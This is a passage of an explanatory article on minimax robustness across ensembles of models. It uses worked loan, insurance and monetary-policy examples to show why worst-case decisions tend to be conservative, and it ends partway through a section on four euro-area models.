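# Worst-case (minimax) robustness across an ensemble of models, and why its decisions are so conservative

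## Choosing one action when several models disagree

Worst-case robustness across an ensemble is a rule for choosing one action when several models predict different results and nobody knows which of them is right. The decision maker finds the worst result of each action across the models, then takes the action whose worst result is least bad. Statisticians call this the minimax rule because it minimizes the maximum loss. People who count gains instead of losses call the same rule maximin. It is common in statistics, engineering, economics and control theory, and Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, treats the search for robustness in those fields as almost synonymous with it.

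The minimax rule is appealing because, if any one of the models is right, the outcome cannot be worse than a figure the decision maker knew in advance. The rule is conservative because it gives up a lot of performance under most of the models to improve the result under the worst one. People who follow it often do something very expensive, or nothing at all.

### How equally accurate models come to disagree

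Here, a model is anything that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. An ensemble is a finite collection of models that predict the same thing and may disagree. Often no model is clearly the most accurate, because many are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions for particular people. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or predictive multiplicity when they mean the conflicting predictions themselves.

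This is possible because accuracy depends only on how many people a model gets wrong. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example with 100 people and two yes/no features, with 25 people for each combination. Everyone with exactly one of the two features has a positive outcome, and everyone with both or neither has a negative one. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff, can get at most three of the four groups right, or 75 people. Four different classifiers reach that score, and each is wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and all four don't agree about anyone. More data of the same kind would not break the tie.

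When two yes/no models disagree about someone, one of them must be wrong, so two models that each err on 25% of cases can disagree on at most 50%, and the four classifiers reach that limit. Marx and colleagues then looked at real data from ProPublica, used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for over 17% of people, and for 44% of people the prediction depended on which near-best model one picked. These figures are maxima because the method searches for the competing models that conflict with the best one.

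Ordinary training produces models that perform similarly but disagree, even without a search for them. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical-image classifiers, 50 for each combination of dataset and network design. Within each batch of 50, only the random starting values in the last layer differed. In the main experiments, all but two of the models were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their batch. Yet the share of cases on which a batch failed to agree ranged from 1.2% for one blood-cell task to 50% for one breast-ultrasound task. Accuracy within one ultrasound batch varied by up to 16%, but there were too few test data to show that the gap was real. Some of these models may well be better than others, but someone who has to act faces much the same problem, because nobody could tell which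 ones.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) also recounts earlier work that found disagreement especially pronounced near decision boundaries, where a small change in the input flips the prediction. This matters for advice because the smallest change that alters a model's answer moves the case just across that model's boundary, where another model is most likely to answer differently.

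### Five loan models and one applicant

A bank has turned down a loan applicant, who could improve the application by adding to their savings. The bank has five models, all about equally accurate, and the applicant does not know which one it will use next time. Model A approves the loan if the applicant adds at least $2,000. Models B and C require $3,000, D requires $4,000, and E requires $12,000. Amounts from here on are in thousands of dollars.

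The *cost* of an action is what the action itself takes in effort, money or distance from the starting point, which here is simply the amount added. The *validity* of an action is the share of models under which it achieves its goal. Adding 3 satisfies A, B and C, so its validity is three fifths, and an action has joint validity if it works under all five. A *loss* is a number for how badly an action turns out under a given model, and lower is better. The loan is worth 10 to the applicant, so the loss is the amount added, plus 10 if the model refuses. For an amount $a$ and a model $i$ with threshold $t_i$:

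$$L_i(a) = a + 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}[a < t_i]$$

The last term is 10 when the amount falls short of the threshold and zero otherwise. The full amount of savings counts as a cost to represent the effort of finding the money. This is a simplification, since the applicant still owns it.

| Amount added | Loss under A | B | C | D | E | Validity | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
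| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 of 5 | 10 | **10** |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 of 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 13 | 3 of 5 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 4 of 5 | **6** | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 of 5 | 12 | 12 |

Amounts between the rows can be ignored. Adding 3.5 wins no approval that adding 3 does not.

Decision theory has no agreed answer to what the applicant should do, even for a table this small. Sniedovich makes the same point about a similar table in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*. The simplest policy is to trust the *nominal model*, the single model the applicant would use if they ignored the uncertainty. Suppose that is B, because the bank runs B today. The applicant adds 3, but if the bank has switched to D or E by then, the applicant has spent the money and the bank refuses the loan.

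Under the *average rule*, the applicant picks the action with the smallest average loss over the models, using stated weights. With equal weights, that means adding 4, for an average loss of 6 and a worst loss of 14. The rule averages losses, not the models' answers. The average of the five thresholds is 4.8, but adding 4.8 would waste the extra 0.8, since it gets the same four approvals as adding 4.

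Under the *worst-case rule*, the applicant looks only at the last column. Its smallest entry is 10, in the top row, so the applicant adds nothing, even though adding 4 or less would be enough for approval under four of the five models. Adding any amount less than 12 risks losing both the savings and the loan, and adding 12 costs more than the loan is worth.

### An expensive action or none

The result changes if the applicant requires every model to approve, instead of counting a rejection as a loss. Only the bottom row then qualifies, so the applicant has to add 12, three times what four of the models need, for a loan worth 10.

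So the same caution about the same five models leads to paying 12 in one version and nothing in the other. The two versions are still closely related. Sniedovich shows in his tutorial that a hard requirement is equivalent to an ordinary worst-case problem in which any violation has a payoff of minus infinity. In the loan example, requiring approval amounts to treating the loan as worth an unlimited sum.

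Suppose the loan is worth $V$ instead of 10. Adding nothing then has a worst loss of $V$, and adding 12 has a worst loss of 12. Adding 4 has a worst loss of $V + 4$, because model E still refuses, so it is always worse than adding nothing. The worst-case applicant therefore adds nothing when $V$ is below 12 and adds 12 when $V$ is above 12. The average rule with equal weights leads to adding nothing when $V$ is below 5, adding 4 when $V$ is between 5 and 40, and adding 12 when $V$ is above 40.

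The requirement version can also fail to give any answer. If the applicant can find at most 8, no affordable amount satisfies all five models. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, gives this as one of two reasons a jointly valid recommendation may not exist. (*Recourse* is advice to a rejected person on what to change.) The other reason is that the models' approval regions do not overlap. For example, a sixth model might reject any sudden deposit of more than 10 as a sign of hidden borrowing. No amount would then satisfy both that model and E, however rich the applicant is. Noorani, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures*, also criticize the worst-case approach because its recommendations are far from where the person started and because it sometimes yields none. Both papers test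 recommendations on real credit data.

The average rule is not clearly better, because its weights need a justification. Equal weights can be justified by Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no ground for preferring one to another. But the answer then depends on how one lists the possibilities. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, an online guide to the maximin rule, gives a standard example of a hidden cube whose side is between 3 and 5 centimetres. The chance that the side is under 4 centimetres is 50% if all side lengths are equally likely, but about 38% if all volumes between 27 and 125 cubic centimetres are equally likely.

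Ensembles have the same weakness. If the bank's engineers had happened to train seven near-copies of model E and one each of the others, equal weights would put seven elevenths of the total on E's threshold. The average loss from adding 4 would rise to about 10.4, and doing nothing would have the lowest average loss, even though the applicant and the evidence were the same. Copies don't affect the worst-case rule, because the maximum loss is the same however many models produce it. This advantage is easy to overlook among the complaints about conservatism.

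### Where the rule comes from

The rule entered statistics through the mathematician Abraham Wald, who outlined it in 1939 and developed it through the 1940s. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he presented a decision as a game in which the experimenter chooses a procedure and "Nature" chooses the truth. He thought the minimax solution reasonable when the experimenter has no known probabilities for the possible truths. He also proved that, under fairly general conditions, it coincides with the action that is best on average under one particular "least favorable" set of weights on those truths. He did not believe that Nature was actually hostile, but wrote that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it were. In 1951, L. J. Savage proposed a milder variant that applies the same rule to regret, the gap between an action's result and the best result possible under the same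 model.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave economists their own foundation for the worst-case rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989. They started from a puzzle about two urns of 100 balls each, one with 50 red and 50 black, the other with an unknown mix. People offered $100 for guessing a ball's colour prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour they are betting on, and no single probability for the unknown urn can explain that. The preference makes sense if a person considers a set of probabilities and judges each bet by its lowest expected value. If the unknown urn could hold any mix, the lowest expected value of a bet on it is $0, against $50 for the known urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions, including a dislike of uncertainty, chooses as if following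 this rule.

### A list of models or a region around one

The loan example applies the worst-case rule to a list of models. Much of the work on robustness applies the same rule to a continuous region around a single model, which leads to different problems.

A region contains every model whose parameters are within a chosen distance of the nominal model's. Suppose the nominal model is B, with a threshold of 3, and the applicant thinks the true threshold could be up to 1.5 higher or lower. The region then contains every threshold from 1.5 to 4.5, and an applicant who wants approval under all of them adds 4.5. Nobody trained most of these models. The worst one is at the edge of the region, so the answer depends largely on the chosen distance, which would have to reach 9 for the region to include a model as strict as E.

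A finite ensemble needs no such distance. Its members can have different architectures or belong to different families, such as a decision tree and a neural network. Jabbari works with a list because two models can be equally good at the task even if their parameters differ completely or they have no parameters in common. But the answer then depends on which models someone happened to include. Dropping E from the five lowers the cost of satisfying every model from 12 to 4.

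In both cases the guarantee holds only for models in the set. If the bank adopts a model with a threshold of 13, an applicant who paid 12 to satisfy all five models has a loss of 22.

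## How the worst-case rule is solved and what it guarantees

Reading down a column of worst losses is enough for five loan models and a handful of amounts. It stops working when the action is a point on a continuous scale, or a list of thousands of numbers. Write $x$ for the action and $L_i(x)$ for its loss under model $i$, with $n$ models in all. The worst-case rule looks for

$$\min_x \; \max_{i} \; L_i(x)$$

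This is awkward to minimize directly, because the worst model changes as $x$ moves and the worst-loss curve has a sharp corner wherever that happens. The standard trick is to add one more number, $t$, as a ceiling on the losses, and to lower the ceiling as far as it will go:

$$\min_{x,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_i(x) \le t \ \text{ for every model } i$$

At the solution, $t$ equals the best action's worst loss across the models. This formulation adds one variable in total and one constraint per model. If every loss is linear in $x$, the problem is a linear program, which ordinary software solves quickly even with thousands of variables.

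The next easiest case is convex losses. A loss is *convex* if an action halfway between two others never has a higher loss than the average of their losses, and likewise for any other mixture. A bowl-shaped curve is convex, but a staircase is not. Standard software also handles these problems well if the allowed actions form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two allowed actions is allowed too.

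A region around a nominal model contains infinitely many models, so the program would need infinitely many constraints. Often a formula for the worst model in the region can replace them. Suppose a buyer orders $x$ units at a predicted price $p_0$, and the true price may differ from it by up to $\gamma$. The worst price is $p_0 + \gamma$, so the buyer minimizes the predicted cost plus $\gamma x$. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) gives the version for many goods, where the added term is $\gamma$ times a measure of the size of the whole order. When no formula is available, finding the worst model is itself a research problem. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the case in which the region contains probability distributions, and much of it covers this search, which it calls "nature's subproblem".

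### An opponent who mixes the models

Imagine an opponent who sees the action and then picks the model that makes it look worst. Now let the opponent choose a set of weights instead, with $w_i$ the weight on model $i$ and all the weights adding up to one, and count the weighted average loss. This extra freedom doesn't help the opponent. A weighted average can never exceed the largest of the numbers in it, and putting all the weight on the worst model reaches that largest number:

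$$\max_{w} \sum_i w_i L_i(x) = \max_i L_i(x)$$

In the loan example, adding 4 has an average loss between 4 and 14 whatever the weights, and the opponent gets 14 by putting all the weight on model E.

The weights are useful because they make it possible to swap the order of play. If the opponent has to announce the weights first, the decision maker can respond to them, and does at least as well as before:

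$$\max_w \min_x \sum_i w_i L_i(x) \;\le\; \min_x \max_w \sum_i w_i L_i(x)$$

By the minimax theorem, the two sides are equal if the set of actions is convex, closed and bounded and every loss is continuous and convex in $x$. Moving first is then no disadvantage. John von Neumann proved the first theorem of this kind in 1928, for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and Maurice Sion published a much more general version in 1958.

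### The least favourable weights

Suppose the conditions hold. Call the common value $V$, the worst-case action $x^*$, and the opponent's best announced weights $w^*$. These are the *least favourable weights* that Wald found behind the minimax rule. Two facts about them follow from one line:

$$V = \min_x \sum_i w^*_i L_i(x) \;\le\; \sum_i w^*_i L_i(x^*) \;\le\; \max_i L_i(x^*) = V$$

Both ends are $V$, so everything in between is $V$ too. Equality at the first step means that $x^*$ minimizes the average loss under the weights $w^*$. Equality at the second means that this average equals the largest loss at $x^*$, which can only happen if all the weight is on models with that largest loss.

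Suppose two models have losses $L_1(x) = x^2$ and $L_2(x) = (x-1)^2 + 0.5$. The first loss is smallest at $x = 0$, and the second is smallest at $x = 1$, where it equals 0.5.

| Action $x$ | Loss under model 1 | Loss under model 2 | Equal-weight average | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | **0.5** | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | **0.5625** |
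| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Below $x = 0.75$, model 2 has the higher loss, which falls as $x$ rises. Above 0.75, model 1 has the higher loss, which rises with $x$. The worst loss is therefore lowest at $x = 0.75$, where both models have a loss of 0.5625. The equal-weight average loss is lowest at $x = 0.5$. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the average loss by 0.0625 and lowers the worst loss by 0.1875.

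The weighted average loss can only be at its minimum at $x = 0.75$ if the weighted slopes of the two losses cancel there. Model 1's loss rises at a rate of 1.5 and model 2's falls at a rate of 0.5, so model 2 needs three times the weight of model 1. The least favourable weights are therefore 0.25 on model 1 and 0.75 on model 2. The answer is the same if the opponent moves first and announces a weight $w$ on model 2. The best reply is then $x = w$, with an average loss of $1.5w - w^2$, which is largest at $w = 0.75$, where it is again 0.5625.

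In this example, someone who follows the worst-case rule makes the same decision as someone who minimizes the average loss and believes model 2 is three times as likely as model 1. That belief comes entirely from the shapes of the loss curves, not from data, and raising one model's loss would change it.

The loan losses are not convex, because they drop suddenly at each threshold, but least favourable weights happen to exist for them too. These weights show how pessimistic an applicant who averages over the models would have to be to add nothing. Adding 4 is no better on average than adding nothing only if model E has a weight of at least 60%. For the same to be true of adding 3, D and E together need at least 70%, and model A can have no more than 20%. Many sets of weights meet all these conditions, including 100% on E and the weights that resulted from the seven near-copies of E.

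Only models tied for worst can have positive weight, but being tied doesn't guarantee it. When the applicant adds nothing, all five loan models are tied for worst at a loss of 10, yet A, B, C and D can all have zero weight.

### Three catastrophe models and the price of a backstop

In insurance, prices depend directly on the least favourable weights. Bernard, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints*, study how a pool of insurers, two reinsurers, investors in a catastrophe bond and a public backstop should divide a year's disaster losses. Each participant scores the risk it holds in its own way, and a planner minimizes the total score. Commercial catastrophe models disagree most about the largest losses, where data are sparse, so the planner guards against three of them at once. Two come from rival vendors, and the third allows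 for a changed climate. The chance that annual losses exceed 130 billion is 0.42% under the first vendor's model, 0.19% under the second's and 0.90% under the climate-adjusted model.

The planner's problem is the ceiling program above, with one constraint for each catastrophe model. Its solution also gives a price for each layer of loss, such as the layer between 130 and 130.1 billion. The planner computes these prices by averaging the models' costs with the least favourable weights. Only models tied for worst can affect these prices. The first vendor's model never does, because the probability of exceeding any given loss is at least as high under the climate model.

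Which of the other two models matters depends on the size of the backstop. Up to about 17 billion of public capacity, the climate model has all the weight. The second vendor's model has the largest average loss but the thinnest tail, and a larger backstop covers the extreme losses that make the climate model the worst case. Between about 17.1 and 21.5 billion the two models are tied and share the weight, and beyond that the second vendor's model has all of it. At the switch, the value of one more unit of public capacity falls from 0.034 to 0.006, even though there is no new evidence about which model is right. For a planner who trusts the first vendor alone, the value is 0.019. The parameters are illustrative, so the figures are of little use for judging real treaties, but a similar sudden change in prices can happen wherever the worst model changes.

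Mixing the models changes nothing when the opponent averages their *losses*. But Bernard and colleagues also found that if the opponent instead averages the models' probabilities, and risk-averse participants score their positions under the blended probabilities, the total can be worse than under any model on the list. A robust treaty for the three models doesn't protect against such blends.

### Finding the action by reweighting the models

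Sometimes the only tool available is one that minimizes an average. Ordinary training of a neural network is like this: it can reduce a weighted sum of losses but has no direct way to handle a long list of constraints. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, showed how to turn any such tool into a worst-case solver. Jabbari uses the same procedure for recommendations to rejected applicants, under the name ORPM. It plays the game between decision maker and opponent over many rounds:

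1. Give every model the same weight, $1/n$.
2. Find the action $x_t$ with the smallest average loss under the current weights.
3. Compute the loss of $x_t$ under each model.
4. Multiply each model's weight by $e^{\eta L_i(x_t)}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the step size, and rescale the weights to add up to one. Models with high losses gain weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $T$ rounds, then return the average of all the actions.

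On the two quadratic losses, with $\eta = 1$, the first action is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 under model 1 and 0.75 under model 2. Step 4 therefore raises the weight on model 2 from 0.5 to 0.62. The best reply is then 0.62, but its loss is still higher under model 2, so that model's weight rises again. The next actions are 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73, approaching 0.75.

If all losses are between 0 and $B$, and one sets $\eta = \frac{1}{B}\sqrt{\ln n / T}$, the average action $\bar{x}$ satisfies

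$$\max_i L_i(\bar{x}) \;\le\; V + 2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{T}}$$

plus the average error made in step 2, if the tool does not find the exact minimum. The argument has three parts. In every round the chosen action is the best reply to the current weights, so its weighted loss is at most $V$. The reweighting rule also keeps moving weight towards the models with the highest accumulated losses. As a result, the weighted loss, averaged over the rounds, is almost as high as the average loss under the single worst model, and the shortfall shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln n / T}$. Together these mean that under every model the loss averaged over the rounds is at most $V$ plus a small error. Convexity does the rest, because the loss of the average action is then no higher than the average of the losses.

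The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. Going from 5 models to 5,000 multiplies it by about 5, although each round also has to evaluate every model. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The bound can also be very loose, because it has to hold for any losses in the range, including ones far less well behaved than the two parabolas in the quadratic example. For that example, with $x$ between 0 and 1, the bound requires about 62,000 rounds to guarantee an error of 0.01, while the run with $\eta = 1$ reaches that error in 30.

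### Losses that are not convex

Without convexity, the last step of that argument fails. In the loan example, adding 0 and adding 12 have losses of 10 and 12 under model E, which average 11. Adding the average amount, 6, has a loss of 16, because the applicant spends the money and E still rejects the application.

The first two steps don't need convexity, so a weaker result holds without it. A decision maker who picks one of the $T$ actions at random has an *expected* loss close to or below $V$ under every model, and it can be well below. Suppose one model approves anyone who sends a payslip, another approves anyone who sends a tax return, and the applicant can send only one document. A refusal is a loss of 10. Either document has a worst-case loss of 10, but tossing a coin between them has an expected loss of 5 under both models. If the weights on the models are announced before the applicant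 chooses, the applicant can also keep the expected loss to at most 5. Choosing after the weights are announced, instead of before, therefore lowers the worst-case expected loss by 5 if the applicant must pick one document outright, and doesn't change it if the applicant can toss a coin. In *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues prove the general version for a learner choosing a predictor against an opponent who reweights the training data. The game may have no equilibrium if the learner must settle on one predictor, but under mild conditions it has one if the learner can randomize.

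The coin toss does little for a single applicant, who ends up with one document that one of the two models will reject. Someone who needs one definite action wants the best single one, but Chen and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently on all problems. This is true even with a perfect tool for step 2 and a modest number of models. Step 2 can also be a problem, because for a neural network it usually gives an action that is only locally best, and then the size of the error in the bound is unknown.

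The problem can be avoided when the action is itself a predictor. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its internal weights, but most common training losses are convex in its *predictions*. Chen and colleagues keep all $T$ networks and average their outputs, which restores the full guarantee. They trained networks this way to read handwritten digits under several kinds of image corruption, with one loss for each kind, and got better results than by training on the average corruption or on each one separately. If the predictor has to answer yes or no and the loss counts errors, the outputs can't be averaged in the same way. Gupta and colleagues show that a majority vote then has at most twice the worst-case error of picking one of the predictors at random.

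### What the guarantee covers

When the solver does find the worst-case action $x^*$, it comes with an exact promise. If the true model is in the set, its loss is at most the worst-case value:

$$\text{true model in the set} \;\Rightarrow\; L_{\text{true}}(x^*) \le V$$

The guarantee that the loss is at most $V$ doesn't require knowing which model is true or how probable any of them is. No other action can guarantee a smaller loss, because each has a loss of at least $V$ under some model in the set. Since an average of losses can't exceed the largest of them, $V$ also bounds the applicant's expected loss when a bank picks one of its five models at random for each application.

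The guarantee no longer holds when the true model is outside the set, as in the earlier case of a bank that adopts a threshold of 13. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* that formal decision theory since Wald has usually assumed that the correct model is in the set, even though nobody can find that model. They instead take the worst case over all possible probability distributions, with a penalty that grows with a distribution's distance from the nearest model in the set. An infinite penalty gives back the ordinary worst-case rule, and a smaller one gives protection outside the set but makes decisions still more cautious.

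The more common response is to enlarge the set until it probably contains the truth. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) explains that when the set is a region around a model of the wrong form, the region must be large to include the true process, which makes the decisions too conservative. Enlarging the set can only raise $V$ or leave it unchanged, so the guarantee becomes more likely to apply but may be weaker.

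The guarantee can be useless. In the loan example, $V$ is 10, the loss from not getting the loan, which the applicant could have known without consulting any model. Kurtz and van Parys argue that this is normal in modern machine learning, where predictions are often accurate but their provable error bounds are many times larger than the typical error. A region wide enough to satisfy the provable bound gives a ceiling too high to help.

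They illustrate the problem with a company choosing where to put a delivery hub. Each customer's frustration grows with the square of their distance from the hub. The company has a forecast of where its customers will be and guards against every distribution of customers within a small distance of that forecast, which includes distributions with a few customers at the far edge of the territory. For any fixed distance from the forecast above zero, the guaranteed level of frustration therefore grows at least in proportion to the size of the territory, and it has no limit if the territory is unbounded.

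## How one pessimistic model can determine the decision

The worst-case value $V$ depends only on the largest losses, so a single model can determine the decision for a whole ensemble. That model may be improbable but predict disaster, predict high losses for every action, contain an unlucky error, or rule out every action that the other models allow. A real ensemble can have all four problems at once.

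### Adding a model never lowers the worst-case loss

Adding a model can only raise $V$ or leave it unchanged, because no action's largest loss can fall when the list of models gets longer:

$$\min_x \max_{i \le n+1} L_i(x) \;\ge\; \min_x \max_{i \le n} L_i(x)$$

Suppose the bank in the loan example had only models A to D. Adding 4 would win approval under all four, for a worst loss of 4, and no other amount does better. With model E in the ensemble, an applicant who minimizes the worst loss adds nothing, for a worst loss of 10. This calculation doesn't use E's probability, so even if there were only one chance in a million that the bank would use E, the applicant would still give up a loan that the other four models would approve if the applicant added 4. An applicant who minimizes the average loss, with equal weights on A to D, keeps adding 4 until E's probability reaches 60%.

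Let $t$ be the fifth model's threshold. If $t$ is 4 or less, the applicant adds 4, which is enough for the other four models. If $t$ is between 4 and 10, the applicant adds exactly $t$. If $t$ is above 10, the applicant adds nothing. Making the fifth model alone stricter can therefore raise the recommended amount from 4 to 10 and then drop it to zero.

Larger ensembles are more likely to contain a pessimistic model like E. Adding an exact copy of a model doesn't change the worst case, but adding a new model from the same training process can. If one training run in 50 produces a model like E, an ensemble of 5 has about a 10% chance of containing one, and an ensemble of 100 has about an 87% chance. An applicant with 100 models is therefore far more likely to do nothing than an applicant with 5, despite having better information about what the bank might do.

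Averaging protects a decision from an improbable model only if that model's losses are limited. *Policy Evaluation in Uncertain Economic Environments* (Brock, Durlauf and West, 2003) recommends averaging for economic policy. The policymaker works out the probability of each model given the data, then picks the policy with the smallest expected loss across the models. *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation* (Cogley and Sargent, 2004) simulates a central bank that uses a simplified version of this method on real US data, quarter by quarter, from 1960 to 2002.

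Their bank had three models of the relation between inflation and unemployment. In one, higher inflation permanently lowers unemployment. In another, the reduction is only temporary. In the third, which follows work by Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, so planned inflation doesn't lower it and the best plan is always zero inflation. By 1975 the Lucas–Sargent model had a probability of almost 1, given the data. Yet at the end of that year the bank's best plan was to lower inflation only from 7.75% to 6.25% over two years.

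The reason is that, for most of the period before 1985, at least one of the other two models implied that a policy of zero inflation would send unemployment out of control, with an infinite expected loss. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite loss is still infinite, so the bank ruled out zero inflation however small that model's probability became. Cogley and Sargent offer this as a reason the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was slow to fight inflation in the 1970s. Their evidence is a simulation, not a record of what officials thought, and the simulated bank often chose higher and more erratic inflation than the country had. But it shows that an averaging rule can behave like a worst-case rule when some losses have no upper limit.

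### A model with high losses whatever anyone does

A model's *baseline loss* is the loss that remains under the best possible action for that model. In the example with two quadratic losses, the baseline was 0 for model 1 and 0.5 for model 2. Now let the second baseline be any number $c$:

$$L_1(x) = x^2, \qquad L_2(x) = (x-1)^2 + c$$

The two curves cross at $x = (1+c)/2$. For $c$ between 0 and 1, that crossing is the minimax action, and the least favourable weight on model 2 is also $(1+c)/2$.

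| Baseline loss of model 2 | Equal-weight action | Worst-case action | Least favourable weight on model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Raising model 2's baseline lifts its whole curve without changing the slope. The equal-weight action stays at 0.5 because it is the point where the slopes of the two curves cancel. The worst-case action depends on the heights of the curves, so it moves towards the action that is best under model 2 as model 2's curve rises. When the baseline reaches 1, the decision maker chooses the same action as if model 2 were the only model. Compared with the equal-weight action, this raises the loss under model 1 from 0.25 to 1 and lowers the loss under model 2 from 1.25 to 1.

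The baseline is the part of the loss that no action can change, so it's a strange basis for a decision. A model that predicts a deep recession under every interest-rate policy has a high baseline, but that is no reason to prefer the interest rate that minimizes the loss in that model. Savage's regret rule removes the problem by subtracting each model's baseline before comparing losses.

### Random errors look like bad news

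Suppose $k$ models each estimate the reward from the same action. Each estimate equals the true reward $\mu$ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each model's estimate is unbiased, but the minimum of the $k$ estimates is biased downward because it has the most negative error.

To find the size of this bias, it's easier to start with the largest error. The chance that all $k$ errors are below $z$ standard deviations is $\Phi(z)^k$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that one of them is. Differentiating gives the probability density of the largest error, and its mean, in standard deviations, is

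$$e_k = k \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, \Phi(z)^{k-1} \phi(z) \, dz$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives this integral as part of a general formula for ranked samples. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the expected smallest estimate is $\mu - e_k\sigma$. It lies 1.16 standard deviations below the truth for 5 models, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With losses in place of rewards, the largest estimate lies above the truth by the same amounts.

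Models trained on the same data share some of their errors, which makes the gap smaller. Suppose any two errors have correlation $\rho$. Each error then splits into a shared part with variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and a private part with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The shared part moves all the estimates by the same amount and is zero on average, so only the private parts contribute to the expected gap, which is therefore $e_k\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

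| Number of models | Gap with independent errors | Gap with correlation 0.5 | Gap with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.82σ | 0.37σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 1.32σ | 0.59σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 1.77σ | 0.79σ |

With a correlation of 0.9, the average of 100 models still has an error of about 0.95σ, hardly better than one model alone, so the smaller gap does not mean that the ensemble is more accurate. The worst-case rule is less pessimistic in that case, but it offers little protection against the error the models share.

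The gap affects the choice between actions only if it differs between them. Estimates are usually noisier for unfamiliar actions, so the worst-case rule favours familiar ones. Suppose a familiar action has a true reward of 1, which every model predicts exactly. A new action has a true reward of 2, but each model's estimate of it has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A decision maker with one model wrongly rejects the new action 16% of the time. Under the worst-case rule, this rises to 58% with 5 models and 97% with 20, while under the average rule it falls to about 1% with 5 models and almost to zero with 20. The gap can grow further when an action has several components and a planner adds up their separate worst errors, as the next section explains.

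### One action has to suit every model

For a given loss ceiling $t$, each model has a set of actions whose loss is at most $t$. A worst-case decision maker can use only the actions in the overlap of these sets. Adding a model can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it.

In the quadratic example with a baseline of 0.5, a ceiling of 0.6 allows actions up to 0.775 under model 1 and from 0.684 to 1.316 under model 2, so the two sets overlap only from 0.684 to 0.775. With a ceiling of 0.55, model 1 allows no action above 0.742 and model 2 allows none below 0.776, so there is no overlap. The worst-case value $V$, 0.5625, is the lowest ceiling at which the two sets share an action. If someone sets the ceiling in advance, as in the loan example when the applicant insists on approval from every model, the overlap can be empty.

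One model can also determine the decision under an averaging rule when some losses are infinite. Cogley and Sargent point out that a central bank with too many exotic models may find no policy that keeps the economy stable under all of them, and so become paralysed. Their own three models did not cause this problem.

Worst-case decision makers can also end up doing nothing when models disagree about the direction of an effect. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, considers a central bank that expects a shock but doesn't know how strongly its policy instrument will act. Suppose the shock will push inflation 2 points above target, and each unit of the instrument lowers inflation by $b$ points. If $b$ could be anything from 0.1 to 1.9, the worst-case choice is to use 2 units. The bank then misses its target by at most 1.8 points, with the largest misses at the two ends of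 the range. If $b$ could be anything from −0.1 to 1.9, the instrument might raise inflation, and the worst-case choice is not to use it at all, which leaves inflation 2 points above target for certain.

The two ranges are nearly identical. If $b$ is really 1, the first bank hits its target exactly and the second misses by 2 points. With the wider range, using 2 units would have missed by 2.2 points at worst, so the second bank gave up a chance of hitting its target exactly to avoid missing by an extra 0.2 points in one extreme case. Barlevy, who defends the worst-case rule against several other complaints, concedes that it has a "tail-wagging-the-dog" quality here. Rejected loan applicants face a milder version of the problem when one recommendation has to satisfy every model, and a later section reports measurements of the effect on them.

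### Four models of the euro area

Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, measured the price of the worst-case rule for an ensemble that a real institution used. Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) had developed four models of the euro-area economy and used them for policy analysis. The models differ mainly in how far ahead people look and how long inflation lasts once it has started:

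- The Area-Wide model was part of the ECB's forecasting process. Its people and firms mostly look backwards, so inflation and output change slowly.
- The Smets–Wouters model describes households and firms that plan ahead, and inflation fades within about six quarters.
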